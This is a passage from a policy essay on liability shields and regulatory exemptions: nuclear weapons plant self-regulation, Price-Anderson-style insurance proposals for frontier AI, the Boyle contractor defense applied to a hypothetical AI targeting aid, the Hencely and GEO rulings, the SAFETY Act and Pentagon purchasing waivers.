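Private companies ran the weapons plants from the beginning. DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, during the Second World War for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. It insisted on a government indemnity, which later contractors at the plants also received, and other military contractors later sought similar ones.

The AEC, and from 1977 the Energy Department, set the weapons plants' safety rules and checked whether contractors followed them. The NRC did not license the plants. Secrecy kept most outsiders from learning what was in the air, soil and water. The officials responsible for safety also had to deliver warheads, and nobody had the power to overrule them when safety and production conflicted.

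Congress passed strict national laws on water pollution and hazardous waste in the 1970s. The hazardous waste law applied to federal facilities except where it was inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act. The Energy Department read that exception as exempting its weapons plants from the law entirely. No court had agreed with this reading when the department began relying on it.

In 1983 the department disclosed that the Y-12 weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had lost track of roughly two million pounds of mercury. The Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation and another environmental group sued. In *LEAF v. Hodel* (1984), a federal judge held that the hazardous waste law applied to Y-12 and that the plant was discharging pollutants without the permits required by the Clean Water Act. After the ruling, the department could no longer exempt itself. It had warned that outside regulation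 would interfere with weapons production, but Congress had already provided for that risk by letting the president exempt a federal facility when the country's paramount interest required it.

### Outside inspectors arrive

The 1986 Chernobyl disaster drew attention to the department's aging reactors. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported in 1987 that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a panel of five experts independent of the department. The board can investigate a plant and make recommendations that the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. It cannot shut a plant or fine anyone, so it has far less power than the NRC has over commercial reactors.

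On June 6, 1989, agents from the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for warheads. They had a warrant to search for evidence of illegal waste storage, treatment and dumping. A decade earlier, it would have been hard to imagine one part of the federal government searching another's weapons plant this way.

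Rockwell International, the contractor, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine. The fine was very large for hazardous waste offenses at the time, but it was less than the performance bonuses Rockwell had earned at the plant. The grand jury wanted to indict individuals, including government officials. Prosecutors refused, in part because the department had known about and tolerated much of the conduct. Self-regulation had given Rockwell a version of the fairness defense, because the department that approved its conduct was both its regulator and its customer.

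The neighbors' lawsuit against Rockwell and the previous contractor, Dow Chemical, lasted from 1990 until a $375 million settlement in 2016. The government's indemnity covered the cost. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department can still indemnify its contractors for everything they owe, up to a cap that was $16.6 billion after its 2023 adjustment. Since 1988, however, the department has been able to fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, and employees who knowingly and willfully break them can face criminal charges.

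States had meanwhile tried to enforce the hazardous waste law themselves. Ohio sought fines over contamination at a uranium plant in Fernald, but the Supreme Court ruled in April 1992 that Congress had not clearly made federal agencies liable for penalties for past violations. Congress established that liability in October with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which also required the Energy Department to produce plans for treating waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous. Many of the department's cleanup sites now operate under state permits, according to *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

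For decades the Department of Energy helped its weapons contractors fight claims from employees who developed cancer or lung disease, and secrecy made exposure records hard to get. In 2000 Congress created a program that pays $150,000 and medical costs to workers with certain illnesses caused by radiation, beryllium or silica. Congress has since added benefits, and the government has paid more than $20 billion in all. The law also gave the contractors a new immunity by barring most other claims against them for the same illnesses.

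The cleanup is far more expensive. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a July 2026 letter to the energy secretary, puts the department's environmental liability at $538.6 billion for fiscal year 2025, out of $667.3 billion for the whole federal government. Work at the remaining sites could continue until 2122. Self-regulation did not cause all of this, since making plutonium would have produced dangerous waste under any rules, and part of the total comes from nuclear energy research. But for decades the plants put waste into leaking tanks and unlined pits, and nobody outside the program could make them stop. The federal total was $212 billion in 1997, and much of the growth since then reflects how little anyone knew about what was in the ground.

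### Why one exemption lasted

The Price-Anderson Act changed who paid for an accident but kept the rules for preventing one. An owner with capped liability still needed a license, had to admit inspectors and could lose the right to operate. After the Three Mile Island accident exposed poor training and instruments, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered changes at every plant in the country. Congress could respond to an alarming accident by tightening regulation without changing the liability cap.

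The weapons plants' exemption allowed no such adjustment. It had removed the inspectors, so problems accumulated unseen until a lawsuit, a leak to the press or a search warrant revealed many at once. By then the department had little credibility left when it defended the exemption. Its security argument had also weakened, because state officials and environmental agents could examine waste pits without learning how to build a warhead.

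Other explanations are possible. No accident has been large enough to leave victims unpaid under Price-Anderson, and the law might not survive one that was. The end of the Cold War made it easier to close weapons plants, although *LEAF v. Hodel* and the safety board came before that. The AEC was also a poor example of an independent regulator, since it both promoted and licensed nuclear power until Congress split the agency. Still, the contractors kept their indemnity after they lost their freedom from inspection, which suggests that Congress will tolerate paying for a strategic industry's accidents much longer than it will tolerate being unable to find out about them.

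### Proposals to copy Price-Anderson for AI

Several researchers and insurers now want a similar scheme for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposed compulsory private insurance, an industry pool, and federally backed reinsurance for the largest losses. Unlike the nuclear industry's pool, which is meant for catastrophes, this pool would pay for smaller, recurring losses.

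Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) consider a closer copy of the nuclear system in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Contributors include people at insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. Allen (2026) summarizes their sketch in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Each developer would cover roughly the first $500 million, and an industry-funded pool would hold tens of billions more. Allen would add federal money above both layers. He prefers this to the federal terrorism insurance program, which the July report describes as a subsidy in practice.

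A standing federal layer of indemnity for AI would be more generous than the current nuclear model, which no longer has one for large reactors. It would be closer to the original Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

The industry pool would also work differently with few members. A $20 billion pool spread over 95 reactors costs about $210 million per reactor, while six frontier developers would owe $3.3 billion each. The richest could probably pay, but a new competitor might not be able to join, and one bankruptcy would remove a large share of the fund.

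One advantage of a small group is that its members can watch each other closely. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. He favors requiring a few large developers to insure their catastrophic risks, ideally through a specialized mutual insurer they own together. Dattani, writing with Trout and Rune Kvist in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), adds that such a mutual could enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research.

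Nuclear operators did something similar after Three Mile Island, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and rate one another's plants. But Joseph Rees, author of the standard account of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought its influence depended partly on the NRC. A plant manager who ignored the institute knew that a regulator could step in. The United States has no AI regulator that can withhold a license, and Stetler presents insurance as a way to avoid needing one. The history of the weapons plants makes this the least convincing part of the plan, because a government that pays for accidents but can't inspect the work has few ways to prevent them.

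Measuring AI harms and tracing them to a developer is a problem too. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem unclear by comparison. A reactor accident releases radiation, which instruments can detect and experts can trace to a plant. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what would count as an "AI incident" for insurance purposes. If a criminal used a model to help write software that shut down hospitals, a court would have to decide how much of the loss the model's developer was responsible for, and the fund could spend years in litigation before it paid anyone.

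Congress knew little about reactor risk when it acted in 1957, as defenders can fairly reply. But reactors changed slowly enough for engineers and insurers to learn from each generation. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so last year's losses may be a poor guide to next year's.

AI companies also mostly lack the first layer of insurance. Allen reports that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and that OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover. More than 60 insurance providers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies. In its October 2026 share-sale filing, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

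Opinions differ on whether the shortage will last. Trout and colleagues think coverage in the billions is possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and standards. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reported that some in the industry consider their warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI policies. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a dedicated market to develop without federal help, as one did for cyberattacks. Allen replies that a backstop would then never pay out and would cost nothing. But a promise to cover the worst losses can weaken precautions even if nobody ever claims on it. His advice to collect incident data before setting the terms is sounder.

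It is also unclear what the public would gain from capping AI developers' liability. In 1957 manufacturers threatened to leave the nuclear industry, and in *Duke Power* the courts found that the plants probably depended on the cap. Frontier AI developers have built and sold their models without one. The better argument for a cap is that their customers are hesitant. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, some 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI over concerns about errors and malfunctions. But insurance for those businesses might solve that problem without limiting what a developer owes to people its model harms.

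## Lawsuit protection for military contractors and anti-terrorism products

Congress capped reactor makers' liability but didn't give military contractors the protection they asked for. In 1988, the Supreme Court gave contractors a legal defense instead. Lower courts later extended the idea to contractors' work in war zones, until the Supreme Court put a stop to this in April 2026.

### Dikes on the Missouri River

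The 1988 defense grew out of a narrower rule about public works. A company building dikes in the Missouri River for the government turned the current toward the Nebraska bank, and its paddle-wheel boats sped up the resulting erosion. The river carried away about 95 acres of the Yearsley family's land. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because Congress had validly authorized the project and the company had only carried it out.

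The Court added in *Yearsley* that if the government had in effect taken the land for public use, the owners could seek compensation from the government. They were not assured of any money, because the lower court had thought that the erosion was not a taking.

### The escape hatch

In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued Sikorsky, the division of United Technologies that had built the helicopter. He argued that Sikorsky had botched a repair to the flight controls and designed the escape hatch badly. The hatch opened outward, so water pressure held it shut, and other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded the father $725,000, but a federal appeals court overturned the verdict.

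Unlike the Yearsleys, Boyle's father had nobody else to sue, because under a 1950 Supreme Court decision the government is not liable for injuries to service members in the course of their service. If Sikorsky had a defense, the family would get no damages.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that such a defense exists. State law cannot make a contractor pay for a design defect in military equipment if

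1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
2. the equipment conformed to them, and
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

This is an affirmative defense, and a jury decides any disputed facts.

No statute contains this test. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote for the majority, argued that a few subjects are "uniquely federal" and that judges may displace state law on them without instructions from Congress. He included military purchasing because a contractor facing liability would either refuse to build what the government ordered or charge more for it. But he also required a significant conflict between state law and some federal policy. He found that policy in the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence but not for their policy judgments. Choosing a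 helicopter design can involve such a judgment, because it can mean trading safety against combat effectiveness. If a jury could hold the manufacturer liable for that choice, Scalia reasoned, the government would end up paying the damages through higher prices.

The first two conditions are meant to ensure that an official, and not just the contractor, considered the feature that caused the harm. The third removes a manufacturer's incentive to keep quiet about a danger it knows of. Without that condition, the manufacturer might lose the contract by giving a warning but would not be liable for staying silent.

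Scalia gave two examples that fall outside the defense. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet the contract and still obey a state rule requiring a safety feature. If a purchasing officer orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no real interest in which way the hatches open.

The argument about prices is weaker than the argument about policy judgments. If contractors charged more to cover accidents, taxpayers would bear the cost of the designs their government had chosen, much as they do under an indemnity. Under *Boyle*, the injured bear that cost instead. The policy argument only works where an official actually made a choice.

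In dissent, Justice William Brennan warned that the government's approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an officer who had never noticed the defect. He also thought the defense could cover anything made to government order, even the elevator in a federal building. He argued that the question belonged to Congress, and listed six bills to protect contractors, introduced between 1979 and 1987, that Congress had not passed. He also quoted Scalia's own statement, from two months earlier, that federal law cannot displace state law unless a statute or the Constitution supports it. The law professor Bradford Clark, in *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption*, likewise describes the decision as arguably a departure from Scalia's usual dislike of judge-made law.

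Lower courts required more than a rubber stamp. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a case about five Navy divers who died in a submarine's diving chamber, a federal appeals court denied the defense because the Navy had signed the drawings without substantively reviewing them. To use the defense, a contractor therefore needs records showing that officials examined the dangerous feature. This requirement may improve oversight, at least before an accident.

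### An AI targeting aid under the Boyle test

Suppose the Army buys an AI model that marks missile launchers in drone video. The contract requires it to find at least 95% of launchers and to return each result within a second. In testing, the developer offers two settings. The cautious one misses 10% of launchers and wrongly marks 1% of other vehicles. The sensitive one misses 3% of launchers and wrongly marks 5% of other vehicles. The Army chooses the sensitive setting in writing.

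That winter, the model labels a snow-covered American ambulance as a launcher. An operator fires on it, killing two medics. Their families sue the developer under state law, and the result probably depends on what they say went wrong.

| The families' complaint | Who made the decision | Likely result under *Boyle* |
|---|---|---|
| The sensitive setting produced too many false alarms | The Army, after seeing the error rates | Defense succeeds |
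| The training images included almost no ambulances in snow | The developer, since the contract did not mention it | Defense fails the first condition |
| An update that the Army had not approved caused the error | The developer | Defense fails the second condition |
| The developer had seen the error before and did not report it | The developer | Defense fails the third condition |

Many failures of trained models would belong in the second row. The developer chooses the data and training method, which produce the model's behavior without anyone writing down how to tell an ambulance from a launcher. The contract is like the one for the air conditioner, but it specifies a detection rate instead of a cooling capacity.

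The first condition is meant to show that an official considered the feature in dispute, and nobody can find a confusion about ambulances by reading a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. This weakens an argument the developer could make, that the Army tested and approved one exact set of weights, which is the most precise specification possible and one to which every copy would conform. If the Army ordered a commercial model by name and version, it would look even more like the buyer of stock helicopters.

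Joint testing would give the developer a much better defense. If the Army's testers had seen the model mistake ambulances for launchers and the Army had fielded it anyway, the choice would be the Army's. But the third condition covers only dangers the supplier knew about. A developer that tests thoroughly has more to disclose than one that hardly tests, so the Army would have to require the testing in the contract.

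### Indemnity under Public Law 85-804

A contractor that doubts it could prove a *Boyle* defense can instead ask the government to cover its losses. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president authorize agencies to make or change contracts without regard to ordinary contracting law when this would help national defense. Since 1971 an executive order has allowed agencies to use this power to indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks". The contract must define the risk, and a senior official must approve the indemnity. The government then pays for losses that insurance doesn't cover, with no fixed ceiling, unless the contractor's senior managers acted in bad faith or committed willful misconduct.

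The Army gave the manufacturer of the anthrax vaccine an indemnity of this kind in 1998. The engineering company KBR had one for its work restoring Iraq's oil industry in 2003. Oregon National Guard soldiers who protected a water plant there later sued KBR over exposure to a toxic chemical, and in 2012 a jury awarded 12 of them about $85 million. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the Oregon court had no jurisdiction over the company. If the verdict had stood, KBR could have asked the government to cover it with taxpayer money.

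An indemnity would suit the maker of the targeting aid better than *Boyle* does, because it would apply no matter who had specified what. The medics' families could also recover in full. But the negotiators would still have to define the hazard, and a clause covering any error by the model would relieve the developer of nearly all the financial consequences of training it poorly.

### Immunity from Iraqi law

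Foreign contractors in Iraq were also immune from Iraqi legal process for acts they performed under their contracts. The American-led occupation authority granted this immunity in Order 17, which it reissued in June 2004, a day before it handed power to an Iraqi government. Only the contractor's home government could waive the immunity.

On September 16, 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater, who were protecting State Department staff, opened fire in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Iraqi investigators counted 17 dead civilians. Iraq could not try the guards. American prosecutors could, but the main statute on crimes by contractors abroad clearly covered only those supporting the Defense Department's work, and Blackwater worked for the State Department. A jury in Washington convicted four guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in December 2020.

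Within weeks of the killings, the State Department tightened supervision by putting cameras in the convoys and sending its own agents to ride with them. The immunity lasted another 15 months. It ended because the United Nations mandate for foreign troops was due to expire at the end of 2008, the United States needed Iraq's consent to stay, and Iraq insisted on jurisdiction over contractors. Under the agreement that took effect on January 1, 2009, Iraq gained the primary right to try the American military's contractors, and Order 17, which had protected other contractors, lapsed.

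The change allowed a Baghdad court to sentence Danny Fitzsimons, a British security guard, to 20 years in prison in 2011 for killing two colleagues. It did not affect the Nisour Square case, because the agreement did not apply to earlier acts. The victims' outrage alone was not enough to end the exemption without a deadline and a government that could refuse to renew something Washington wanted.

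### Battlefield immunity in American courts

Iraqis who said that they or their relatives had been abused at Abu Ghraib prison sued two contractors, Titan, which supplied interpreters, and CACI, which supplied interrogators. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the suits, 2 to 1. It relied on a part of the Federal Tort Claims Act that keeps the government immune from claims arising out of the military's combatant activities in wartime. The court inferred that people also could not sue a contractor under state law if the military had integrated the contractor's staff into those activities and still commanded them.

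The *Saleh* rule went much further than *Boyle*. A contractor no longer had to show that the government had approved its actions, and it could be protected even if it had broken its orders. Judge Merrick Garland dissented, arguing that *Boyle* was never meant to protect a contractor that had violated federal policy. But other appeals courts adopted versions of the rule, including the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, the Carolinas and other nearby states.

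### The Bagram bombing

The Supreme Court took up the question after a suicide bombing in Afghanistan. The military had a policy of hiring Afghans at its bases, and it approved Ahmad Nayeb for work at Bagram Airfield although it knew he had been involved with the Taliban. A subcontractor of Fluor, an American company, employed him in the vehicle yard. In November 2016 Nayeb left work and walked around unescorted for nearly an hour, wearing a bomb he had built on the base with tools from the yard. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, and Nayeb set off the bomb. It killed five people and wounded 17, including Hencely, whose skull it fractured.

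The Army's investigators called Fluor's complacency and poor supervision the main cause. Fluor was supposed to keep Nayeb in constant view outside his work area, but it relied on a sign-out sheet run by another Afghan employee. Hencely sued for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts dismissed his case under the *Saleh* rule.

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Supreme Court reinstated the suit against Fluor, 6 to 3. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that no statute or constitutional provision blocked the suit, and he cited the same passage of Scalia's that Brennan had used in his *Boyle* dissent. *Boyle* did not protect Fluor either, because it covers a contractor only when the government directed the conduct at issue in the suit. The Army had required Fluor to hire Afghans, but not to let one of them roam the base. Thomas compared the contract to the air conditioner contract,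 a comparison he took from Garland's dissent.

The government had supported Fluor and wanted courts to block any suit that arose from both combatant activities and work within the scope of a contract. But Thomas noted that in 2008 the Defense Department had warned contractors not to expect to escape liability to outsiders for their own negligence. He also pointed out that Congress knows how to protect contractors when it wants to, as it had for companies in the nuclear weapons testing program.

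Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that running a base in a war zone is a job for the federal government alone. He predicted that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military for letting Nayeb in, and that it would demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders to do so. That is plausible, but such a trial could also usefully test the Army's account of the bombing. The Army investigated the bombing after having cleared Nayeb itself, so it had some reason to emphasize the contractor's mistakes, and Fluor has a strong reason to look for the Army's.

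Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defense contractors were likely to reconsider their risks and prices, as Scalia would have expected. It also noted that plaintiffs can now proceed by showing that a company departed from what the government wanted. The government will hold much of the evidence for this. Hencely could rely on an unusually frank Army report, but other plaintiffs may face a state secrets claim.

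*Hencely* matters for AI because developers often sell access to a model, with engineers to help run it, whereas *Boyle* was about equipment. For services, the developer would have to show that the military ordered or authorized the conduct in question, and it is hard to argue that the military ordered a model's unexpected error.

### A defense, not an immunity

In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided two months before *Hencely*, the U.S. Supreme Court settled what kind of protection *Yearsley* gives. Detainees at a private immigration detention center in Colorado alleged that GEO had made them clean the common areas without pay, under threat of solitary confinement, and had paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO said that its federal contract authorized these policies. The trial judge found that GEO had developed the policies on its own and ruled that the case should go to trial. GEO appealed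 at once, claiming that it shared the government's immunity from suit.

The justices unanimously ruled that the contractor could not appeal before trial. An immunity is a right not to stand trial, so an appeal after the trial comes too late to protect that right. Justice Elena Kagan explained that *Yearsley* is a defense to liability instead, because it helps only a contractor that acted lawfully and within valid instructions. A company that loses on this defense before trial can appeal at the end.

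The distinction greatly affects how long a case is delayed. The detainees sued in 2014 and were still waiting for a trial in 2026, and GEO's appeal of the trial judge's ruling had alone taken more than three years. Contractors that rely on *Yearsley* must now go through the case, including the exchange of documents and testimony, before an appeals court will consider whether the judge was wrong.

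### The verdict against CACI

A second group of Abu Ghraib detainees sued CACI in Virginia in 2008, and their case lasted long enough to involve nearly every protection in this section. According to Fortune (2024), they argued that CACI's interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" detainees for questioning. They did not allege that the interrogators had inflicted the abuse themselves. By the time of trial, the only remaining claims were under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over certain violations of international law.

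The first jury could not agree, but in November 2024 a second jury awarded each of the three plaintiffs $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, $42 million in all. The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in March 2026. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026) explains why the court rejected CACI's defenses. CACI could not share the government's immunity because it had never argued that the government authorized the specific acts. The *Saleh* rule did not apply because it displaced state law, and these claims were federal. State secrets had not prevented CACI from contesting the facts.

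The plaintiffs lost the verdict anyway, for a reason unrelated to military contracting. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that courts may not create new claims for human rights violations under the Alien Tort Statute. It left room for claims resembling those recognized in the 18th century, such as piracy. The plaintiffs argued that CACI had behaved like pirates, as the Fourth Circuit had said in March. On August 28 the Fourth Circuit rejected this argument and ordered the case dismissed, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court on November 30 to restore the verdict, as their lawyers announced in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026).

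*Hencely* might have helped them if they still had claims under state law. The decision removed a special protection for contractors in the same year that foreign victims lost their main way of suing any company over torture.

### The SAFETY Act

Congress eventually wrote the contractor defense into a statute for a different set of firms. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies that made security equipment feared ruinous lawsuits if a product failed to stop another attack. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets the Department of Homeland Security approve anti-terrorism products and services for either of two levels of liability protection.

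The lower level, designation, mainly caps the seller's liability for an act of terrorism at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. The Act also rules out punitive damages. If an airport scanner missed a bomb, the victims could collect no more from its manufacturer than the required insurance, and there is no industry fund to pay them more, as there is for reactors.

Certification is the higher level, and a seller needs designation to get it. According to PSPA's guide to the program, *Safety Act Designation*, certification adds a presumption that the government contractor defense applies. If the presumption holds, the scanner's manufacturer pays nothing. To defeat it, victims must show that the seller misled the department through fraud or willful misconduct in its application.

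A certified seller thus gets the benefit of *Boyle* without meeting its conditions. The customer can be a private company, and no official needs to have approved the specifications for a government purchase. The department instead reviews whether the product will perform as intended, meets the seller's own specifications and is safe to use.

The program covers much more than scanners. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that the Department of Homeland Security had approved more than 1,000 technologies in the program's first 15 years. Approvals expire, so the number now in force may differ. The ten most recent approvals on the department's *Approved Technologies* list, all from July to September 2026, include an anthrax detector for mailrooms, a type of fence, and the security programs of a football stadium and a baseball park.

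The best-known attempt to use the Act in court ended without a ruling. In October 2017 a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel owned by MGM Resorts killed dozens of people at a concert below. The concert's security company had SAFETY Act certification. In 2018 MGM sued more than 1,000 victims, asking federal courts to declare that the Act barred their claims against MGM because it was the security company's customer. This reading was doubtful, because PSPA's guide says a customer remains responsible for its own negligence. The Act also applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security declares an attack an act of terrorism, and the Secretary had never done so for the shooting. MGM settled in 2019 for up to $800 million.

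Some AI products already qualify. The department has designated DedroneTracker.AI, which detects and tracks drones, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Dedrone receives SAFETY Act designation from DHS*. It also approves products still in development, such as another drone detector that had approval as a test product in 2019 and later earned full designation, according to Defense Advancement's *AeroDefense Achieves DHS SAFETY Act Designation*. Trained models fit this program better than they fit *Boyle* because the department can judge a system by its test results, even if no one specified its behavior in advance. Frequent updates would be a problem because a seller has to go back to the department before making significant changes.

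Extending the Act to general-purpose models would take new legislation. Congress would have to cover harms other than terrorism. A 2013 House bill proposed to do this for serious cyberattacks, but it failed. Congress would also have to protect frontier developers who might be sued because their models helped an attacker, whereas the seller of a scanner is sued because its product failed to stop one. The Act's rationale is that the country needs more of the product for its protection, which is a much weaker argument when the product is part of the danger.

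## Waivers of defense purchasing rules

Purchasing rules affect every sale, while contractors need protection from lawsuits only when something goes wrong. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 generally requires federal agencies to let any qualified company bid. When only one company can supply what the military needs, competition can't hold down the price, so a 1962 law usually requires the company to disclose its cost figures and certify that they are accurate, complete and current.

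If a radar maker tells the Pentagon that metal castings will cost $8 million and hides a quote it already has for $6 million, the government can later recover the $2 million difference, the profit the company added to it, and interest. Government auditors can examine the company's books to find such overcharges. On large contracts, the company must also follow federal cost accounting standards, which may mean running a separate accounting system.

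Companies that sell mostly to the public often decide that military work isn't worth the trouble of following defense purchasing rules. The armed forces then miss out on those companies' technology, which is the usual security argument for waiving the rules.

### Ways around the rules

An agency can limit bidding to chosen companies if publicizing its needs would compromise national security. But it has to justify the decision in writing and invite as many companies as is practicable, and it can't limit bidding merely because a project is classified. The winner normally still has to certify its costs.

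Commercial-item status exempts a company from certifying its costs, on the theory that other customers keep the price reasonable. That works well for office software, but the legal definition also covers products "of a type" that the public uses, even if the company has offered them for sale and nobody has bought one.

An "other transaction" agreement avoids nearly all the standard rules at once. Congress first allowed these agreements in 1989, for research by the Pentagon's advanced projects agency, and later extended them to the whole department and to prototypes and production. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), the two sides start from a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate the terms they think necessary. To use one for a prototype, the Pentagon must include a "nontraditional" contractor or a nonprofit research institution in a significant role, rely mainly on small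 businesses, or have the companies share the cost, unless a senior official approves an exception. If companies competed for the prototype, the Pentagon can award the production work to the winner without another competition.

### The Boeing tanker lease

Congress can also waive competition for a single deal. In December 2001 it let the Air Force lease up to 100 Boeing 767s as refueling tankers. The provision named the aircraft, so no other manufacturer could bid. The Air Force's tankers were old and the war in Afghanistan was wearing them out, but the deal would also help Boeing, whose airline orders had collapsed after September 11.

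The Air Force then treated the tankers as commercial items, so Boeing didn't have to certify its costs. The Pentagon's inspector general objected in 2004 that there was no commercial market for military tankers. By then, the official who had negotiated with Boeing was facing criminal charges.

Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force purchasing official, had discussed a job at Boeing with its chief financial officer, Michael Sears, while she was still handling the lease. Boeing hired her in January 2003 and fired both of them that November. Druyun pleaded guilty to conspiracy and admitted she had accepted a higher price than she thought appropriate, partly as a "parting gift" to her future employer. She received nine months in prison, and Sears received four months and a $250,000 fine. In 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle this matter and another involving documents from its rival Lockheed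 Martin.

Congress withdrew the authority for the lease in October 2004. Boeing won a competition in 2011 to supply tankers based on the same aircraft, under a contract that capped what the government would pay for development. Boeing has since lost more than $7 billion on the program.

Druyun might have acted corruptly under ordinary rules too, but other officials could then have compared the price she negotiated with competing bids or certified costs.

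### Future Combat Systems

Senator John McCain, who had led the investigation of the tanker lease, next turned to Future Combat Systems, the Army's largest modernization program. It was a plan for lighter armored vehicles, robots, drones and sensors, all linked by one network. In 2003 the Army hired Boeing to manage its development under an "other transaction" agreement worth almost $15 billion. Officials argued that the agreement's flexible terms suited a design that was still changing.

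Congress had created these agreements to attract companies that avoided military work, but Boeing was one of the Pentagon's largest contractors. McCain complained at hearings in March 2005 that the agreement lacked basic protections for taxpayers. In April the Army agreed to replace it with a conventional contract, which restored certified costs, the accounting standards, and a law restricting job discussions between officials and bidders.

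The new contract didn't save the program. The estimated cost rose from about $92 billion in 2003 to more than $160 billion in 2006, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled the vehicles in 2009, after the Army had spent roughly $18 billion. The main trouble was that the Army had committed itself to technology that didn't yet work. Conventional contracts give auditors better evidence about costs, but they can't fix that problem. GAO reports a similar explanation for the 2023 cancellation of a howitzer that the Army had developed under an other transaction agreement.

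### The waiver outlives both scandals

In both cases, Congress or the Army ended one program's special treatment but left the underlying powers in place. Other transaction agreements then became far more common. GAO found that the Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through them in fiscal 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. Most of the growth came before 2021, when the inflation-adjusted total was already nearly $17 billion.

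In 2025 the defense secretary made these agreements the default for certain software programs, and President Trump ordered the Pentagon to prefer them for purchases generally. Spending under the agreements hasn't jumped so far. GovSpend, a company that tracks government purchasing, puts the total for all federal agencies at $18.3 billion in fiscal 2025, slightly less than the year before.

The Pentagon can't say how well the agreements work. It doesn't systematically track which prototypes lead to conventional production contracts. It compiled a list of 48 such contracts by hand for Congress, but GAO found that only seven of them qualified. About half the prototype money goes through consortia, whose managers pass it on to members, and the records often don't identify the company doing the work.

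About 94% of spending under the waiver from fiscal 2021 to 2024, or $59 billion, went to agreements in which a nontraditional contractor played a significant part. The Pentagon doesn't know how much of that money reached those contractors, although bringing in newcomers is the justification for the waiver. The "nontraditional" label also covers large, established companies such as Microsoft, because it depends mainly on whether a company has recently done military work under the full cost accounting standards. The Army gave Microsoft a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, then scaled it back after technical problems.

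Of 18 weapons programs that GAO examined, ten had moved or planned to move to conventional contracts, as Future Combat Systems did. Officials said the change gave them a better view of costs and reduced the risk of overpaying. These moves were voluntary, which suggests that the Pentagon sees the waiver as most useful early in a project.

Congress has also loosened the ordinary rules. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 raised the contract size at which companies must certify their costs from $2.5 million to $10 million. This will save paperwork, but high prices can go unnoticed on small contracts. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that TransDigm, an aircraft parts maker, had earned excess profits on 46 of the 47 parts it examined. Most of the contracts were too small to require certified costs, even under the lower threshold in force then.

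The fiscal 2027 proposals were more modest, as Field (2026) explains in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. As of July 2026, the House version would have applied fewer contract clauses to commercial products and sped up the previous year's reforms. The Senate version included more reporting requirements and would have restricted some officials' travel until they met set objectives. Williams (2026) reports in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* that a Senate panel also wanted to limit the Pentagon's direct investments in companies and create a board to oversee them. Another proposal would add an antitrust provision for AI developers to the bill.

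### AI companies and "any lawful use"

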